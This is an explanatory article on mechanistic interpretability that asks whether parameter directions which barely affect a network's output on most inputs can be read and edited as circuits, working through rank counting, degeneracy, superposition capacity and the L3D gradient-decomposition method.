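# Can Parameter Directions That Leave Most Outputs Unchanged Be Read and Controlled as Circuits?

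## The claim and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. This requires splitting a network into parts simple enough to study, and it isn't obvious what those parts are. The units engineers build in (single neurons, whole layers, or the attention heads that carry information from one position in a text to another) often do several unrelated jobs, or only a piece of one. Some researchers instead look for the parts in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and this line of work has grown since 2025. A small language model has tens of millions of parameters, and the largest have trillions.

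On any one input, most ways of changing a neural network's parameters barely alter the output, and a few alter it a lot. Some researchers infer that the network consists of separate circuits, each a part of the computation that does one identifiable job and is active on only some inputs. If they are right, each circuit corresponds to a direction or a part in parameter space, and one could read what the circuit does, strengthen or weaken it, or remove it while the rest of the network keeps working.

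Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, state the premise as an assumption of their method. For a given input, many components of a model's parameters take no part in the computation, so changing them does not affect the output, while changing the components that do take part alters it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, likewise assume that any given input uses only some of a network's mechanisms, because otherwise nobody could divide the network into functional units. They add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

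### Why look at parameters and not at activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network produces while it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Activations relate to parameters roughly as the calculated values in a spreadsheet relate to its formulas.

Most interpretability work studies activations. The most popular method, sparse dictionary learning, looks for a large set of directions in activation space such that a few of them add up to approximately the activation on any given input. Researchers then try to interpret each direction as a feature, such as "this text is a legal contract". These features describe what information is present at some point in the network, but Chrisman and colleagues argue that they reveal little about how the network computed them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*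 (2025) adds that because features can split into narrower ones, activation methods have not yet produced a standard way to break a model into a small set of reusable mechanisms.

Some activation-based methods try to explain the computation itself. For example, researchers train a transcoder, which is wider and simpler than a layer of the network, to imitate that layer. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the transcoder has a different mathematical form from the original layer, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the weights that perform the computation. They say this makes it hard to predict the effects of editing the weights, or how the network will behave on a different kind of data from the one studied.

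Avoiding those two drawbacks is also roughly what people hope to gain from studying parameters. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of the same work from the company behind it, gives an example. A model's weights might encode the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Removing that fact from the weights should do no harm on a prompt that doesn't call for it. If a researcher can find the part of the weights that holds the fact, that part is also the natural place to change or erase it.

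Activations still matter. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes two complementary views, in which activations represent information and weights read it, transform it and write the result. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai also point out that the weights alone do not determine how to divide them up, so they use activations to narrow the choice.

### Directions, gradients and rank-one parts

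A network is a function f(x, W) of an input x and a vector W containing all its parameters. A parameter direction v is a vector of the same length as W that gives the proportions in which to change each parameter. A step of size δ along v changes the parameters from W to W + δv. If this step barely changes the output on x, v is inactive on x.

The gradient of the output lists how fast the output changes as each parameter changes. For an output that is a single number, and for a small step,

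f(x, W + δv) ≈ f(x, W) + δ (v · ∇f),

where v · ∇f means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. A direction with v · ∇f = 0 is inactive as far as small steps go. The formula promises nothing about large steps, and a good deal turns on that gap.

Language models output probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers usually measure how far one set of probabilities is from another with the KL divergence, D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p is the original probabilities and q is the altered ones. It is zero when the two agree. If a model chooses between two words and gives one of them 90%, an edit that lowers this to 80% produces a divergence of about 0.04, and an edit that lowers it to 10% produces about 1.76. The divergence from the network's own unaltered output is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero in every direction.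 Methods that rely on gradients therefore need some other output to compare with, and Chrisman and colleagues use the network's output on a second, randomly chosen input.

Most of the parameters sit in weight matrices. A weight matrix M takes a vector of activations h and returns Mh, and one can always write it as a sum of rank-one matrices:

M = u₁r₁ᵀ + u₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each term maps h to (u rᵀ)h = (r · h)u. It measures how much of the direction r is present in h and writes that amount along the direction u. If h contains nothing along r, the term contributes nothing. The textbook way to find such a sum is singular value decomposition, which returns no more terms than the matrix's rank, the smallest number of rank-one terms that can make it up. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, with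 some interference between them (researchers call this superposition).

The extra freedom worsens an old ambiguity, which is that a matrix can be split into rank-one components in more than one way. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, splits exactly into a horizontal and a vertical part, or into parts along the two diagonals, and both splits are equally valid. So the fact that a set of rank-one components adds up to the right matrix is no evidence that the network uses those components in particular.

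A rank-one component of one matrix is also a vector in the full parameter space, with zeros for every other matrix. Unlike a direction alone, it has a definite size and sign. Chrisman and colleagues' method learns directions, and does not distinguish a direction v from its opposite. One can move the weights along such a direction, but "removing" it has no fixed meaning. Removal makes sense for components that add up to the original weights, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) defines them.

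### Two paths, worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = b₁ ReLU(a₁x₁) + b₂ ReLU(a₂x₂)

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, in which case the neuron is off. Let a₁ = 2, b₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 and b₂ = 3. The first input travels only through a₁ and b₁, and the second only through a₂ and b₂, so the circuits are clearly these two independent paths.

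| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden neurons | Output y | Gradient for (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 3, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | (1, 2, 3, 1) |

The second path is inactive on both (1, 0) and (1, −1), but for different reasons. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) write the gradient for any single weight as the product of the weight's input activation and the sensitivity of the output to the neuron the weight feeds. The gradient is zero if either factor is zero. On (1, 0), the input to a₂ is zero because x₂ is zero. On (1, −1), the input to a₂ is −1, but the neuron it feeds is off, so the output is not sensitive to that neuron. The input to b₂ is the hidden neuron's activation, which is zero in both cases.

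A neuron's weighted sum can also be zero when every input is active. A neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ gets zero from the input (1, 1), because that input has no component along the neuron's weight direction, (1, −1).

The two kinds of inactivity differ in how far the weight a₂ can change without affecting y. On (1, 0), a₂ can take any value and y stays at 2. On (1, −1), y stays at 2 as long as a₂ is positive or is removed by setting it to zero. But if a₂ is changed to −1, the hidden neuron receives (−1) × (−1) = 1 and switches on, and y jumps from 2 to 5. The gradient is the same in both rows of the table, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

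Some flat directions have nothing to do with circuits. For example, changing a₁ from 2 to 4 and b₁ from 1 to ½ leaves the output the same on every possible input. This is the simplest form of degeneracy, in which many parameter settings give the same function, and it doesn't show which part does which job. The directions relevant to circuits are inactive on some inputs but not others.

### Three claims that are often run together

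The statement "the network is made of circuits" combines three separate claims, which we can call sparsity, recurrence and isolation. All three hold in the two-path network, which makes it easy to miss that they are separate. Reading a network requires sparsity and recurrence, while controlling it also requires isolation.

Sparsity is the claim that few directions matter on each input. If a researcher deletes most of the components on some input and the KL divergence stays close to zero, that is evidence for sparsity. If most deletions noticeably changed the output, that would be evidence against it. But most directions can be unimportant on an input even in a network with no separate paths. For example, y = b ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) has a single neuron. When the neuron is on and both inputs are nonzero, all three weights matter. Yet the gradient is one direction in a three-dimensional parameter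 space, and small steps at right angles to it leave y unchanged to first order. Two of the three independent directions are therefore flat, so finding flat directions on single inputs, however many, can't show that a network contains circuits.

Recurrence is the claim that the same few directions are reused across inputs and that each does one job. The online version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an example of sparsity without recurrence. In it, each training input has its own component, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is marked as needed only there. Each input uses exactly one component and every output is correct, but the result is a lookup table that doesn't generalize to new inputs and can be built without looking inside the network. To rule this out, the paper requires that the components marked as unneeded on an input be removable in any combination,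 not only all together.

A component would support recurrence if it responded to one recognisable kind of input and continued to do so on fresh data. The support would be stronger if the method found the same components when restarted from different random numbers. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, ran this check on a small language model for two short prompts and found strong agreement overall. Evidence against recurrence would include components that increase in number whenever the researcher allows more of them, differ from run to run, or respond to unrelated inputs.

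Chrisman and colleagues ask how to treat a circuit that is relevant to every output and serves as a sort of scaffolding for more specific circuits. Although it always recurs, it is never inactive, so it doesn't fit a definition that requires circuits to be inactive some of the time.

Isolation is the claim that one can move along a direction, or remove it, and change only the behaviour that belongs to it. In the two-path network, raising b₂ from 3 to 4 changes the output wherever x₂ is positive and nowhere else. Such clean separation is unlikely in real networks. Chrisman and colleagues think it highly unlikely that their circuits lie at right angles to one another in parameter space, because that would limit how many a network could hold. If circuits share weights, a step along one will also change the behaviour of others, and isolation becomes a matter of degree. Anyone who claims isolation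 should therefore state how large a step they mean and how much change in other behaviour they would accept.

The test for isolation is to intervene on a set of components and check what else changes. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer language model around two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Removing the components specific to these prompts destroyed the completions and left the output on other text almost unchanged. A naive decomposition based on only the two prompts reproduced the completions just as correctly, but removing its components badly damaged the output on other text, so a set of components can account for an output without being isolated.

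The opposite result would be an edit no better targeted than a random one. Cao and colleagues report roughly this result when they apply the method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to single weight matrices in three larger pretrained models. They were comparing it with their own method, so an independent replication would be useful.

Redundancy complicates all three claims. A network may have two mechanisms that can each do the same job alone. Removing only one leaves the output unchanged, so that mechanism looks inactive even on an input where it was active. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that a decomposition could miss such a mechanism entirely, because the other is enough to reproduce the behaviour. They regard the problem as unresolved for this whole family of methods.

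## Theory: why most parameter directions do nothing on a given input

Because a network has far more parameters than outputs, most parameter directions must be flat on any single input. This follows from simple algebra and holds for every network, whether or not it contains circuits.

### Counting the flat directions

Suppose a network has n_w parameters and produces n_o numbers on some input. Stacking the gradients of those numbers gives the Jacobian J, a matrix with n_o rows and n_w columns. A small step of size δ along a parameter direction v changes the outputs by about δJv. J has only n_o rows, so its rank is at most n_o, and the directions with Jv = 0 form a space of at least n_w − n_o dimensions. If the output is a single number, only one dimension can affect it to first order.

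For example, the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026 has four layers and about 28 million parameters outside its embedding matrix. It scores each of 50,277 possible next tokens using the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. If the unembedding (the matrix that turns the final vector into scores) stays fixed, the other weights can influence a next-token prediction only through those 768 numbers, so J has rank at most 768. That is about 0.0027% of 28 million, so at least 99.997% of the dimensions have no first-order effect on one next-token prediction. The paper gives the sizes but not this percentage.

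A random direction usually has a small component in the 768 dimensions that matter, so it is not completely inactive. By the same arithmetic, that component is about 0.5% of the direction's length.

Nothing here depends on training. A network with random weights satisfies the bound just as well, so sparsity, at least for small steps, is nearly guaranteed. (Deleting whole components is a large step, and the count doesn't promise that the output will survive it.)

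The bound also loosens quickly as more inputs are considered together. Each additional prediction can make up to 768 more dimensions matter, so one full context of 512 tokens could involve 393,216 dimensions, or 1.4% of the total. After about 36,500 predictions, or 71 full contexts, the bound allows every direction in the network to matter for at least one prediction. It would therefore be informative to find that millions of predictions rely on a much shorter list of directions, with only a few used each time. Bushnaq and colleagues report a result of this kind, with 9,972 rank-one components used across the data and an average of 205 used at each position in a text. These are the relevant quantities to measure, but the method is trained to use few components, so the numbers need checking by other means.

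### Why an output stays the same

An output can fail to change for several reasons, and only some of them have anything to do with circuits.

| Reason | On which inputs | How far one can move | Could it mark a circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry: changes to two sets of weights compensate exactly | All | Any distance, along a curved path | No |
| The activations contain nothing along the direction that the weights read | Some, or all | Any distance | Yes, if other inputs do contain it |
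| The neuron that the weights feed is off | Some, or all | Until the neuron switches on | Yes, if other inputs switch it on |
| Two working parts cancel | Those where the effects are equal and opposite | Depends on the parts; only joint changes keep the balance | Not an unused one, since both parts are at work |
| The slope is zero but the curvature is not | Varies | Small steps only | Not by itself |

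Attention heads have a larger symmetry than the rescaling of a₁ and b₁ in the two-path network. A head reads information through a value matrix W_V and writes it through an output matrix W_O, and these matrices affect the network's output only through their product W_O W_V. Replacing W_V with CW_V and W_O with W_O C⁻¹, for any invertible matrix C, therefore leaves the output unchanged on every input. In the four-layer model each head has a width of 128, so C has 128 × 128 = 16,384 free entries. Across 24 heads that makes 393,216 dimensions, or about 1.4% of the model's 28 million parameters. Rescaling neurons adds no exact symmetry here, because the model uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that doesn't scale in the same way. These symmetries therefore explain only a small part of the flatness on a single prediction.

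Unread directions explain far more, though this too is partly a matter of counting. A matrix with 768 inputs receives only one vector h at a given position in the text. Any change to the matrix that gives zero when applied to h has no effect at that position, and 767 out of every 768 dimensions of possible changes are of this kind. So a weight direction that is unread on one input suggests a circuit only if it also passes the test of recurrence.

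Some parameter directions have no effect on the output for any input in the training set. In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues show that this happens whenever the activations in a layer are linearly dependent, meaning that some can always be calculated from the others. Each dependence adds one such direction for each neuron in the next layer. These directions aren't circuits, because they do nothing on the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues add that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, pushes the weights towards zero along these directions, so the network ignores the change if new data break the dependence.

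The same paper describes a version of this for neurons. If two ReLU neurons switch on and off on exactly the same inputs, one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights, within limits, without changing the output. In a real model the neurons would match only approximately, so mixing them would change the output slightly. Neurons that always fire together may well belong to the same circuit, but being able to mix them shows only that the division of the computation between them is arbitrary, not what the circuit does.

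Cancellation is the most misleading of the five. Suppose one part of a network adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3. A test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would count both as unneeded, although both are active. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method is stricter. It requires that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, so it counts both as needed.

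### Directions that matter only together

Two parameter directions can each be inactive on every input, at any step size, but active together. For example, the network f(x) = a·b·x with a = b = 0 outputs zero on every input. Changing only a or only b, by any amount, leaves the output at zero because the other parameter is still zero. But setting both to 1 gives f(x) = x.

The gradient is (bx, ax), which is (0, 0) at the starting point, so it doesn't show that moving both parameters together changes the output. Moving both by δ changes the output by δ²x, which is only 0.0001x for a step of 0.01 but x for a step of 1. So we can't assume that directions that are inactive when tested one at a time are also inactive together.

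This is less of a problem for removal than for editing, because when a and b are both zero there is nothing to remove. But an edit that moves along several unused directions at once could create a behaviour that moving along any one of them alone would not.

If a stays at 0 but b = 3, the output is again zero on every input, so removing the path changes nothing. Yet the gradient for a is bx = 3x, and raising a by δ adds 3δx to the output. This starts a computation that the trained network never performed, but a researcher who sees the clean, proportional response may conclude that they have found a circuit.

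The output responds to a component that was not involved in the computation, so the converse of Chrisman and colleagues' starting premise fails. This matters for any method that looks for circuits in gradients. It also means that a successful edit shows what the network can easily be made to do, which may differ from what it was doing before.

### What singular learning theory says about degeneracy

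The directions discussed so far are flat on one input at a time. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with flatness over a whole dataset, and uses volume to measure how degenerate a solution is.

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the trained solution's. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly because many parameter changes barely increase the loss.

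If the loss is w², the values of w with loss below ε fill an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. If the loss doesn't depend on w, λ = 0. If a network has N parameters, of which N_free have no effect and the rest each add a squared term, then λ = ½(N − N_free), and 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) turn this into an "effective parameter count".

The count 2λ is sensible even for f(x) = a·b·x. The average squared change in the output is proportional to a²b², which is zero on both axes and positive everywhere else, so the settings that preserve the function form a cross rather than a plane. Here 2λ is 1, whereas counting free directions one by one would suggest that neither parameter matters.

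The theory predicts that learning favours solutions with a low λ. The argument assumes a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings and, after n data points, weights each setting by e^(−nL), where L is its loss. A region with more settings whose loss is close to the minimum gets more of the total weight. Networks trained by gradient descent are not Bayesian learners, and Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the predictions apply straightforwardly only at the global minimum of the loss, which real networks may not reach.

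They propose two changes to make the theory usable for interpretability. The first replaces the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's. Under the training loss, two networks that make different mistakes equally often would count as the same. The second keeps ε at some finite size, because they see a trained network as an algorithm plus some noise that isn't worth explaining.

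The effective parameter count depends on the tolerance ε. If the loss is c²w² + w⁴ with small c, λ is ¼ at a coarse tolerance and ½ at a fine one, because the squared term dominates only when w is close to zero. The count therefore doubles even though the network is the same. Bushnaq and colleagues describe how to choose ε as an open problem and suggest that the choice should depend on the question being asked. So there may be no single correct count for a network.

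### From degeneracy to modules

The same paper then argues heuristically that more modular networks tend to be more degenerate. If two modules share no variables, a free direction in one stays free however far one moves along a free direction in the other, so their degrees of freedom add up. If some variables in the first module feed into the second, a change in the first can disturb the second. Only free directions that leave those linking variables unchanged are guaranteed not to do so. With more links, fewer directions are guaranteed to stay free, so λ is higher, other things being equal. If learning favours low λ, it should therefore favour modular networks.

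The paper also estimates the effect of weak links between modules. At tolerance ε, a link with weight w removes a share 1 − 2(log w / log ε) of the freedoms that a full-strength link would remove. If ε = 0.0001, a link of weight 1 removes the full amount, one of weight 0.1 removes half, and one of weight 0.01 removes none. Modules can therefore be effectively separate at one tolerance and connected at a stricter one.

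The authors acknowledge that they hold the weights between modules fixed and don't work out what extra freedom those weights might add. They also say that non-modular solutions might outnumber modular ones so heavily that training usually ends in a non-modular one, or that a real network might have no modular solution with a low loss.

Even if modular networks tend to be degenerate, a degenerate network need not be modular. For example, if a layer's neurons are all on for every input, that layer and the next act as a single matrix. The layer is highly degenerate because the weights can change in many ways without changing that matrix, but this doesn't separate the network's functions into modules.

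*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a companion paper, tested part of this programme. Its method changes the coordinates of a network's activations to remove features that don't affect the output, and is meant to minimise interactions between the remaining features in neighbouring layers. The method worked on two toy models, one trained on modular addition and the other on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. It did not work well on the language models Tinystories-1M and GPT2-small. In some cases the interactions were sparser than with principal component analysis, but they were still relatively dense, and the features were no easier to interpret.

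That is evidence against the idea that removing degeneracy is enough to reveal a network's structure. It isn't conclusive, because the method uses a basis, which can't have more directions than the space has dimensions. If language models rely on superposition, no basis could separate all their features. The method also removes only what is irrelevant across the whole dataset, whereas each circuit is supposed to be irrelevant on only part of it.

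### Degeneracy on part of the data

Chrisman and colleagues reason that if a model is highly degenerate with respect to all its training data, it probably has additional degeneracies with respect to any subset of that data.

Under the behavioural loss, a change that exactly preserves the output on every input also preserves it on any subset of inputs, so a subset has at least as many exactly free directions as the whole. This is true of any subset. Even ten sentences drawn at random would have a great deal of extra degeneracy, just by rank counting. The existence of subset-specific degeneracy therefore does little to support the circuit hypothesis. Better support would be evidence that a meaningful kind of input, such as computer code, leaves particular parts of the network unusually free and makes others unusually important.

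*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measured this in two-layer attention-only language models. It defined a version of λ that varies only the weights of one chosen part of the network and computes the loss on one chosen kind of data. A large random sample of the training data would look much like the whole, so comparing code with the full mixture is a fair test of whether the kind of data matters.

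To estimate λ, they randomly vary the chosen part's weights near their trained values, with a pull back towards those values and towards low loss, and record the average rise in loss. A large rise means the part's weights have little freedom to change without raising the loss on that data.

Wang and colleagues' clearest result concerns two induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" comes up again, they help to predict "Potter". The two heads had almost identical coefficients on the full mixture of training data, but on code from GitHub head 1:6 had a significantly higher coefficient than the other. This suggested that head 1:6 had specialised in patterns found in code. To check, they ablated each head and looked at where the predictions worsened most. For head 1:6, these tended to be patterns involving punctuation and special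 characters, which is consistent with specialisation in code.

This is decent evidence that degeneracy depends on the kind of input in a way that matches what parts of the network do. However, the estimator assumes that the weights sit at a local minimum of the loss, which nobody can confirm in practice. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that its values are accurate in transformers, though they have reason to trust their ordering. Their coefficient is also a single number, so it measures how much freedom a head has but doesn't identify which directions are free. The researchers also chose both the heads and the data in advance.

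*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, describes its method as the reverse of picking a subset of the data and measuring its degeneracy. The method searches for parameter vectors that can be removed on some inputs, and the search also produces the subsets. If it works, it supplies the directions that Wang and colleagues' number does not identify.

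*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) takes the measuring approach further by studying small language models through "susceptibilities", which describe how strongly a part of the network responds to a slight change in the mix of data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows on from that work.

### How many circuits can share one set of weights

If networks contain many circuits, those circuits presumably have to share weights. A separate line of theory studies how many circuits can do so before they interfere with each other. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that a network of width d with error-correcting layers could emulate logic circuits of width around d^1.5.

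In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) replaced the logic gates with arbitrary small neural networks. They showed how to pack many of these into one large network, as long as only a few are active on any given input. The number of small networks that fit grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the large network, not just the number of neurons.

In their construction, the large network's parameter vector is a sum of vectors, one for each small network. If real networks are built like this, there are separate vectors for parameter decomposition to recover. Each circuit takes some minimum amount of information to specify, so a network can't have more circuits than parameters, although it can have more features than its activation space has dimensions. Bushnaq and Mendel warn that real networks probably don't work exactly like the construction, and that nobody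 knows whether real data are sparse in a way that would encourage it.

Some of the mathematics turned out to be wrong, because the errors would have grown too fast over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) repairs it with a modified construction. Let the large network have D neurons per layer, let each circuit need d, and let at most z circuits be active at once. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the maximum number of circuits is about

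T_max ≈ D² / (z²d²).

For D = 1,000, d = 4 and z = 1, this gives 62,500 circuits, compared with 250 if each had its own neurons. Allowing two active circuits reduces the total to 15,625. A network that only stored features, without computing anything from them, could hold a number of features that grows exponentially with D.

The price is interference, which arises as follows. The construction represents each neuron of a circuit by several neurons of the large network and reads off its value by averaging them. Different circuits share some of these neurons. When a circuit is active, its signal spills into the inactive circuits it shares neurons with, producing an error of roughly √(zd/D) relative to the signal. Mostly this does no harm, because the construction assumes that an inactive circuit tolerates small disturbances and its ReLU neurons stay off. But a neuron that an active circuit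 has switched on lets noise through along with the signal. The weights of the inactive circuits are still present, and they carry the disturbance back into the active circuits at the next layer. By layer l this error has grown to roughly

√((l − 1) z T d² / D²).

It depends on T, the total number of circuits, as well as the number of active ones. So in this theory, deleting even an inactive circuit should slightly change the output, perhaps for the better, since this removes some noise. These small changes could add up when thousands of circuits are deleted.

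The theory also predicts that each circuit should touch only a small fraction of the neurons, since any connection that passes signal also passes noise. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies dense circuits in a toy model, points out that the existing constructions generally rely on weights that are mostly zero. These constructions prove that such an arrangement is possible, but not that training finds it.

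*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the corrected theory by setting a network's weights by hand. Each circuit had four neurons per layer and repeatedly rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle when a separate on-off signal was on. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits, a little over twice the 250 that would fit without sharing neurons.

With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for the first four of five rotations, and the worst circuit did so for only two. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. The errors grew faster than the theory predicted because noise became strong enough to switch on neurons belonging to inactive circuits. Those neurons let in more noise, which switched on more neurons. The post calls this a "seizure".

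In the discussion below the post, one of its authors says the framework works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. For a network of this size that comes to 250 circuits, the same number that would fit with no sharing. The limit of 62,500 applies to very wide networks and is little help in predicting what a network with 1,000 neurons per layer can do. The authors think better error correction would let the computations run through more layers, but they doubt it would make room for many more circuits.

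The authors speculate that language models can memorise so many facts because many facts don't need circuits of their own. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so a single mechanism for producing "Paris" could serve both. If so, there would be fewer circuits to find, which would make a network easier to read. But it would also be harder to control, because removing the part that supplies one fact might damage others that end in the same word.

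Bushnaq adds that in early decompositions of models such as GPT-2 Small, he rarely saw more rank-one pieces than there are neurons in a layer, and he doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight. The four-layer model is roughly consistent with this, as it has 9,972 components and 12,288 neurons in its MLP layers. But these counts come from methods that reward using few components, so they can't independently confirm that the networks contain few circuits.

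Circuits may be hard to tell apart even without interference. *Ping Pong Computation in Superposition* describes a noise-free construction, and Bushnaq and colleagues discuss an example in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers of only 21 neurons, with one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that start from, or end at, the same neurons, and each group sums to a rank-one matrix. Each input needs only one component whether or not the groups are split, so a method that only minimises the number of components used per input would return eight components instead of 64. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a penalty on components that are active often, which favours splitting them, though they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

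## Finding shared directions by decomposing gradients

Capacity theory estimates how many circuits could share a set of weights, but it doesn't provide a way to find them. Chrisman and colleagues look for them with Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), which searches for a small set of directions shared by the gradients of many inputs. Each input has its own gradient, but if a network consists of circuits that are active on only some inputs, thousands of gradients should all be mixtures of a much smaller set of directions, with only a few directions in each mixture.

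### The algorithm

L3D leaves the network's trained weights W₀ alone and trains two matrices, V_in and V_out. V_in has one row per direction and V_out has one column per direction. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of inputs. For each input xᵢ, pick another input x_r from the batch at random and record the network's output on it, y_r. This is the reference output, which stays fixed.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence D between the two outputs, gᵢ = ∇_W D(f(xᵢ, W), y_r), at W = W₀. D is a normalised squared error if the network outputs plain numbers and the KL divergence if it outputs probabilities.
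3. Compute cᵢ = V_in gᵢ, which has one entry per direction.
4. Across the whole batch, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
5. Map what is left back into parameter space with V_out. This gives the reconstructed gradient ĝᵢ.
6. Adjust V_in and V_out to reduce the normalised error L = ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖, then rescale every column of V_out to length 1.

The columns of V_out are the directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks.

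Step 4 keeps a fixed fraction of the entries, which Chrisman and colleagues set to 10% in all their experiments. With 32 inputs and 100 directions, it keeps 320 of the 3,200 entries, or ten per input on average, though some inputs may keep more and others none. With only five directions, it keeps an average of half an entry per input, and they think this explains much of the error in one of their toy models.

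Limiting the number of directions forces inputs to share them. If there were as many directions as gradients, each gradient could have its own direction, and the result would be another lookup table.

The two-path network from earlier is small enough to work through by hand. It computes y = b₁ ReLU(a₁x₁) + b₂ ReLU(a₂x₂), with weights (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) = (2, 1, 1, 3). Let D = ½(y − y_r)². The gradient of D is then (y − y_r) times the gradient of y.

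| Input | Output y | Reference y_r | Gradient of D | Entry for path 1 | Entry for path 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | (−1, −2, 0, 0) | −2.24 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 5 | (−3, −6, 0, 0) | −6.71 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | (0, 0, 3, 1) | 0 | 3.16 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | (3, 6, 9, 3) | 6.71 | 9.49 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Every gradient is a weighted sum of v₁ = (1, 2, 0, 0)/√5 and v₂ = (0, 0, 3, 1)/√10, one for each path. These two directions therefore reconstruct every gradient, and here they match the circuits. If L3D could keep only one entry for the input (1, 1), it would keep the one for path 2, and the error would be 6.71/11.62, or 0.58. In the last row the two outputs happen to be equal, so the gradient is zero and the pair provides no information about the directions.

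### The choice of reference output

Chrisman and colleagues wanted the reference output to be a neutral baseline that represents what the network typically outputs, so that moving towards or away from it would be meaningful. They considered three candidates.

The simplest is a uniform output, with the same value everywhere. It ignores the training data, and they expected it to favour directions that affect unusually high or low outputs. They also considered the average output over the data or the batch. This average reflects the data, but it can lose correlations between outputs. If a network outputs (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, the average is (½, ½), which the network never produces.

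They settled on the output for another randomly chosen input. This is always an output the network really produces, although the randomness could slow training. They call this the most principled choice, but did not test the alternatives rigorously. In early prototypes, all three options gave reasonable results on toy models.

Chrisman and colleagues also suggest changing the reference to study narrower questions, either by replacing the random pairs with pairs chosen to isolate one behaviour or by comparing two models' outputs on the same input.

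### Keeping the directions small

Stored in full, each direction is as large as the network. For a network with 28 million parameters, 100 directions would take 2.8 billion numbers for V_out and the same again for V_in. L3D therefore gives each direction a compressed form, the Tucker decomposition. For a weight matrix, this means writing the direction's entries as

A G Bᵀ,

where G is a small core matrix and A and B are tall, thin matrices. If the weight matrix is 256 × 256 and the core is 25 × 25, this takes 13,425 numbers instead of 65,536. The same idea works for the larger arrays of weights in image networks.

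Chrisman and colleagues also use the compression because they expect a circuit to have a lower rank than the whole network, since it handles fewer features. They chose the ranks somewhat arbitrarily, and a circuit that needs a higher rank would be truncated or spread over several directions.

A single L3D direction can cover several weight matrices, with a low-rank piece in each. In the two-path network, v₁ includes both the weight that reads x₁ and the weight that writes to the output. A rank-one component belongs to only one matrix, so anyone who wants a circuit across several matrices has to group components afterwards.

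### Impact scores and interventions

To find out which inputs a direction matters for, Chrisman and colleagues calculate an impact score. For input xᵢ, reference yⱼ and direction vₖ, it is the absolute value of the entry from step 3:

I(xᵢ, yⱼ, vₖ) = |(row k of V_in) · ∇_W D(f(xᵢ, W), yⱼ)|.

They average this over many references, because a single reference might happen to resemble the output. To intervene, they move the weights along the direction and run the network again, computing f(x, W + δvₖ). Since vₖ has length 1, δ is the length of the weight change.

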